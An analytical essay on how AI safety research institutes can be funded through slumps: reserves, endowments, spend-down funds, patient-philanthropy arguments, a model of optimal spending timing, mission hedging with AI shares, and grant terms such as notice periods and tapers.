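Suppose the institute depends on yearly donations, and a slump cuts them by 60% for four years. Its income falls to $4 million, which leaves a gap of $6 million a year, or $24 million in all. A $20 million reserve runs out after three years and four months, eight months before donations recover.

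A small early cut would make up the difference. If managers reduce costs by 10% as soon as the slump begins, the gap is $5 million a year and the reserve lasts exactly four years. If they wait two years, they have to cut 20% to make it last as long, and if they wait three, 40%, or about twelve of the 30 staff. Managers with a full bank account are tempted to delay because donors might return next year. They can't know in the first month how long a slump will last, but they can reverse a 10% cut much more easily than they can rebuild a team.

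The institute may also spend the reserve before the slump arrives. No outsider has to approve the spending, and in a boom there is always another good researcher to hire. Donors can make this worse if they see $20 million in the bank and decide the institute doesn't need their money.

A five-year grant that covers all of an institute's costs works well if a slump starts soon after the grant does. If the slump starts three years into the grant, the money runs out two years into the slump, when new funders are hardest to find. The funder may also fail to pay. Ontario canceled a five-year agreement with CIFAR after one payment because a new government had other priorities, while the FTX Future Fund could not pay its grants because it had run out of money. A binding contract would have helped CIFAR but would have done little for FTX's grantees, who would have been among many creditors.

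The endowment would also shrink in a crash, from $222 million to about $156 million if markets fell 30%. Under three-year averaging, it would pay about $9 million in the first year. If markets never recovered, it would pay $8 million in the second year and $7 million a year after that. Over four years the institute would receive $31 million, almost twice the $16 million it would have received in donations during the slump. The institute would still have to shrink by 30% eventually, but it would have two years to prepare. This assumes trustees follow the formula, which many American universities did not do after losses.

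A funder can also choose something between a grant and an endowment, a fund that is gradually spent down. A fund of $100 million that earns 5% a year after inflation could pay the institute $10 million a year for about 14 years, until roughly 2040, and $125 million would last for 20. Such a fund would give the institute most of the security of an endowment for about half the price, but the money would eventually run out.

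Many donors don't make this comparison. Schmidt (2013), in *“Deliberate Deployment” or Perpetuity?*, complained that billionaires' accountants, lawyers and financial advisers all recommend a private foundation with a professional staff and a diversified endowment. More recently, David Callahan writes in *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* that perpetual foundations seem almost obsolete, because donors such as Bill Gates and MacKenzie Scott prefer to give their money away within a limited time. Callahan still defends permanent foundations, but AI safety is an unusually weak case for one. If very powerful AI arrives within a few decades, the most important work will have to happen before then.

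### The case for waiting

Money in an endowment or a reserve isn't paying for research today. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, thinks donors usually give too soon. His *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) argued that a philanthropist who cares about the future as much as the present should, in most circumstances, invest most of the available money for later. A patient philanthropist in this sense holds money back, whereas a patient funder such as Gatsby pays the same people year after year.

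Much of the case for patient funding rests on compound interest. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*, Trammell pointed out that American shares had returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Land prices show how little buyers pay for ownership in the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land, so a buyer willing to wait a century could own it from then on for the other 10%.

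Trammell also expects later donors to know more. A philanthropist two hundred years ago could not have paid for malaria nets, because nobody knew how the disease spread. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the present were the time in all of history when money could do the most good.

Trammell's advice can be hard to follow. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, he thought patient philanthropists should probably not spend on it, since governments and less patient donors were willing to pay. The same reasoning favors counter-cyclical funding of AI safety. A donor who accepted this reasoning would save while others are giving $1.85 billion a year and spend when those donors withdraw.

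Wiblin and colleagues raised several objections to funds meant to last for centuries. A war, revolution or financial collapse could destroy such a fund. Its trustees could drift from the founder's aims and serve themselves, or they could follow those aims long after others had recognized them as wrong. The Rhodes scholarships, for example, originally went only to white Christian men. An AI safety endowment's aims could also become outdated without any moral failing. If someone had created one in 1985 to study the dangers of expert systems, its trustees could have done useful work by 2012 only by departing from the founding document.

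In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Yarrow Bouchard objects that poor people can invest too. At 7% a year, $10 billion would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century, whether a donor invests it or gives it to poor people who buy the same shares. The recipients would be at least as well off with the money now, because they could also choose to spend it. The obvious reply is that people in urgent need would spend most of it, and their descendants would receive much less than $8.68 trillion. Bouchard would probably answer that this is their choice to make.

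Neither argument has much bearing on AI safety. A research institute can't pass its money to the people it hopes to protect, and the value of its work depends on when AI becomes dangerous. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends waiting, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing extinction risk changes over time.

### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a complicated one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. The model imagines that a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that AGI turns out well. In its simplest form, money *M* grows at a rate *r* and shrinks by annual spending *x*:

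*M*′ = *rM* − *x*

Spending adds to a stock of research *R*, with diminishing returns:

*R*′ = *x*^η

The funder then chooses its spending to maximize

∫ *p*(*t*) × 1/(1 + *e*^(−*l*(*R*(*t*) − *R*₀))) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time *t*. The fraction is the chance of success if it arrives then. That chance rises slowly at first, then steeply as research approaches the level *R*₀, and then levels off. The constant *l* sets how steep the middle part is.

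Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3, which means that doubling the research budget speeds up research by only 23%. This is a reason to spread spending over many years. AGI might arrive soon, which is a reason to spend sooner. In the full model, the funder also buys influence over AI developers, and half of that influence fades within about three years. A funder that bought a lot of it in 2022 would have little left by 2040.

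The best spending rates, averaged over the years from 2022 to 2030, depend on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe:

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The last column gives a range where their text gives different figures in different places. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is coming soon, but slower spending if AGI is decades away, because then a small fund can save until it is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

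The most useful result for choosing between instruments compares the best spending schedule with a constant 4% a year, which is close to an endowment's payout. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best schedule does 12% to 39% better, depending on the difficulty. With a median of 2050, it does 2% to 12% better. Choosing an endowment is therefore a much bigger mistake if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. The loss in the middle case is less certain, since Cook and Corlouer give 15% in one place and about 30% in another. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year.

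These numbers are all imprecise. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". It represents research by universities and companies poorly, and it assumes that safety spending can't delay AGI.

The biggest omission from Cook and Corlouer's model is a crash. The main version assumes that the money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. The $32.3 billion estimate of effective altruist donors' wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried. Cook and Corlouer published the model on October 24, 2022, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later. Someone who had followed their advice would have spent more of that money while it existed. But a funder that expects a crash also has a reason to move some money into safer assets.

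Other models give lower rates. Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* found that the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if AGI was close. Dickens says the model is certainly wrong but may still be right in the ways that matter.

### The case for spending now

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, favors giving quickly. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it also approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Jeff Kaufman and his wife had been giving away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on their savings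 to give 81%. Kaufman's *Donating 80% while it still counts* describes the present as a critical window. Like Coefficient, he wants organizations to be ready for gifts from people who became rich in the AI boom.

*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) makes the same case more bluntly and criticizes funders that behave like endowments. Its examples include the OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion without saying when it will spend it, and the Future of Life Institute, which reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out about $30 million in 2025. If the institute holds $300 million to $600 million, it paid out 5% to 10% of its assets, which is normal or generous for a foundation. That rate looks slow only to someone who expects the crucial decisions within a few years. The essay comes from someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, a field that would benefit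 from faster giving.

Preparing for later gifts is a good reason to spend now only if the gifts arrive. If they don't, a donor who saved would be better able to help the organizations that had grown too large.

### What the chance of a long delay changes

Suppose a funder can spend a dollar now or invest it for ten years at 5% after inflation, which turns it into $1.63. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives before the ten years are up. Assume that money for safety research is useless after that. If a later dollar does *v* times as much good as a dollar today, waiting is better when

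1.63 × (1 − *p*) × *v* > 1

If a later dollar does as much good as a present one (*v* = 1), waiting is better when *p* is below about 39%. For waiting to break even, a later dollar has to do 1.23 times as much good as a present one if *p* is 50%, and about three times as much if *p* is 80%.

Informed people disagree widely about *p*. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

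On Patel's forecast, it makes sense to spend quickly. By the end of 2030 the endowment would have paid the institute about $40 million and would still hold most of its $222 million, whereas a five-year grant starting in 2027 would pay for the whole period. On Erdil's forecast, the institute has an even chance of still being needed in 2040. It would need three five-year grants in a row to last that long, and it could lose its funding at each renewal. Erdil's *p* for the next ten years is probably a little under 50%, so the decision depends mostly on *v*.

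Saved money is most likely to arrive in time if AI progress slows down, so *v* and *p* are connected. In a slowdown, AI fortunes would probably be smaller, other donors would have lost interest, and a dollar would go further. If AI stalls for ten years and safety funding falls by 80%, a saved dollar could easily be worth three of today's. So *v* isn't necessarily low, even though Anthropic's staff and founders may give away tens of billions of dollars and leave few good projects without money. The possibility of a slowdown is a better argument for saving some money for AI safety than compound interest is, and it applies to modest sums, because a funder doesn't need to hold back half its wealth to keep a few good teams together.

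A slump in AI funding might not give safety researchers much extra time. *What happens if we have another AI winter?* points out that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind set out from the start to build AGI, and suggests that a funding crisis might delay AGI only from 2030 to 2040. It also doubts that safety researchers could use those ten years well if the slump had damaged their credibility. Savings would not restore that credibility, but would let some researchers keep working while their work was largely ignored, as Hinton and Schmidhuber did.

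Funders who expect transformative AI to take decades may still have reason to spend now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China, which matters more if there are decades to go but takes so long that it has to start early. Most teams at Coefficient Giving work on subjects that would be useful across a range of arrival dates for transformative AI, and in 2025 it started a separate team to plan for arrival within a few years.

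Money may also remain useful after transformative AI. In the comments on *AI stocks could crash*, Todd argued that, unless the chance of catastrophe is very high, much of a donor's impact could come from how their money is used afterwards. That would favor saving more, though not necessarily for safety research.

### Investing for the moment of need

A funder that saves has to choose investments, and those with the highest expected return may not be the best choice. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017), a US Federal Reserve paper, set out the first formal model of mission hedging, the strategy behind some AI safety donors' holdings of AI shares. For example, a charity that fights lung cancer could own tobacco shares. If smoking increased, tobacco companies would make more money, so the charity would have more to spend when more people needed its help.

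Suppose the charity moves a little money from an ordinary share to a tobacco share. Let *V* be the good that one more dollar would do, which changes with events. In Roth Tran's model, the move changes the charity's expected success in proportion to the sum of three terms:

average *V* × (difference in expected returns)
+ (difference in market risk) × Cov(*V*, market return)
+ Cov(*V*, difference in company-specific returns)

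Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. The first term favors whichever share should earn more. The second matters if the charity's needs follow the whole economy. The third term is the reason for mission hedging. An ordinary investor owns many shares to remove company-specific risk, but the charity benefits from that risk if tobacco profits and smoking rise together.

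Roth Tran also considered why few foundations do this. Donors may object, although 64% of private foundations received no donations in 2011. Foundations may also worry that buying the shares helps the company, but Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors would need to control about 20% of the investment in polluting companies before those companies cleaned up, far more than one foundation owns. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2019), Roth Tran said that the strategy suits only foundations with a specific cause, so a university could still have good reasons to sell its oil shares.

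AI safety looks like a natural use for mission hedging. A contributor to the discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* named it as one of the two most promising uses, because many donors are already sure that AI safety is a priority. This certainty matters because donors who tie their money to one cause lose some freedom to switch to another.

Dickens tested AI shares as a hedge in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022) and usually found them worse than an ordinary diversified portfolio with some borrowed money, because they did not track AI progress closely. Dickens put the correlation at 0.3 at best. Across all American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged 0.21, and was close to zero after subtracting the movements of the whole market. An index of semiconductor companies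 followed AI test scores barely better than the S&P 500 did, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.15.

Those data end by 2021, when Google's AI research had little effect on its share price and few listed companies worked only on AI. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, investors can buy something much closer to a pure hedge. The correlation is probably higher than Dickens found, though still far from perfect.

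The bigger problem is that AI safety needs money in two opposite situations. If AI advances very fast, there is more urgent work to do. If AI shares crash, there may be less urgent work, but most of the money for it disappears. Suppose a fund starts with $100 million, and a boom and a bust are equally likely. An ordinary portfolio ends with $105 million either way. A portfolio of AI shares ends with $180 million in a boom and $30 million in a bust, which also averages $105 million.

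| | Value if a dollar does twice as much good in a boom | Value if a dollar does twice as much good in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary portfolio | 157.5 | 157.5 |
| AI shares | 195 | 120 |

Each figure is the expected good done, measured by how many millions of dollars would do the same good at the less urgent time. AI shares are clearly better if the danger matters most and clearly worse if the funding shortage matters most. A commenter on *AI stocks could crash* drew the second conclusion and recommended investments that rise when AI shares fall, to make good use of the extra time after a crash. Roth Tran's formula allows for either choice. For example, a charity that trains unemployed people should avoid shares that follow the market, because it is needed most when the economy is weak.

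The donors expected to fund AI safety already own enormous amounts of AI stock, so the field as a whole is well hedged against fast progress. An institute's reserve is meant to cover a bust. If the $20 million were in AI shares that fell 60% at the same time as donations dropped, only $8 million would be left, enough for 16 months instead of 40. Cash or short-term government bonds would earn less in a boom, but the institute would have plenty of other income then. For the same reason, a foundation that wants to keep AI safety going through a crash should hold few AI shares, even if its donors think they are the best investment available.

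### Notice periods, tapering and other terms

*We need unhobbled donors* notes that the small number of AI safety funders makes it hard to give founders credible promises of future funding. Grant terms can make such promises more credible without a larger budget.

A notice period requires a departing funder to keep paying for a fixed time, and a taper then reduces the payments in steps. For the $10 million institute, a notice year at full funding, followed by a year at two-thirds and a year at one-third, costs $20 million. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute similarly gives scientists two more years of support when it ends their appointments. The taper also makes it easier to find a successor, because a new funder has to supply only $3.3 million in the first year after the notice period, not the full $10 million.

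The promise gives the institute three years' warning for $20 million, the same amount as a two-year reserve, and the funder pays that money only if it leaves. But the promise is worthless if the funder goes bankrupt, as FTX did. To avoid this, the funder could put the $20 million in a separate account at the start, controlled by an independent trustee who would release it when the regular payments stop. This would also keep the institute from spending the money in a boom and the funder from withholding it in a slump. Lawyers would need to make sure that the funder's creditors couldn't claim it.

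A rolling grant protects the institute against a badly timed expiry. Each year the funder decides whether to add another year at the end, so if it refuses, the institute still has four years of funding in which to adjust. The institute still costs $10 million a year, but the funder has $40 million to $50 million committed at any time and can't use that money for a better idea. Funders who expect transformative AI by 2030 would probably accept this more easily than funders who expect it in 2040, because they think they are paying for the whole period until then anyway.

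Even one long grant that covers half the budget makes a reserve last much longer. Suppose a grant pays $5 million a year and donations supply the other $5 million. If donations fall 60% for four years while the grant continues, the gap is $3 million a year, and $8 million of the $20 million reserve is left at the end. If the grant expires after two years and nobody replaces it, the gap rises to $8 million a year and the reserve lasts three years and nine months. Several smaller grants that expire in different years would reduce that risk.

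Boards can also write rules for reserves. A sensible rule would allow withdrawals only after income has dropped by, say, 20%, require a 10% cut in costs within six months, and set a deadline for refilling the reserve once donations recover. The board should adopt the rule in a good year, when no one's job depends on the details.

An endowment for AI safety needs a way to spend its capital quickly. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a clear warning that AGI was about to arrive improved the outcome by 36% if 10% of the remaining money was then spent within six months. With a year's warning and 20% of the money spent, the gain was 56%. But somebody would have to decide that the warning was real. Trustees who read Patel's essay in November 2026 might already have started spending the capital, while trustees who found Erdil more convincing would have waited. A cap on withdrawals, perhaps a quarter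 of the remaining capital in any one year, would limit the damage from a false alarm while still letting the trustees spend more than two-thirds of the money in four years.
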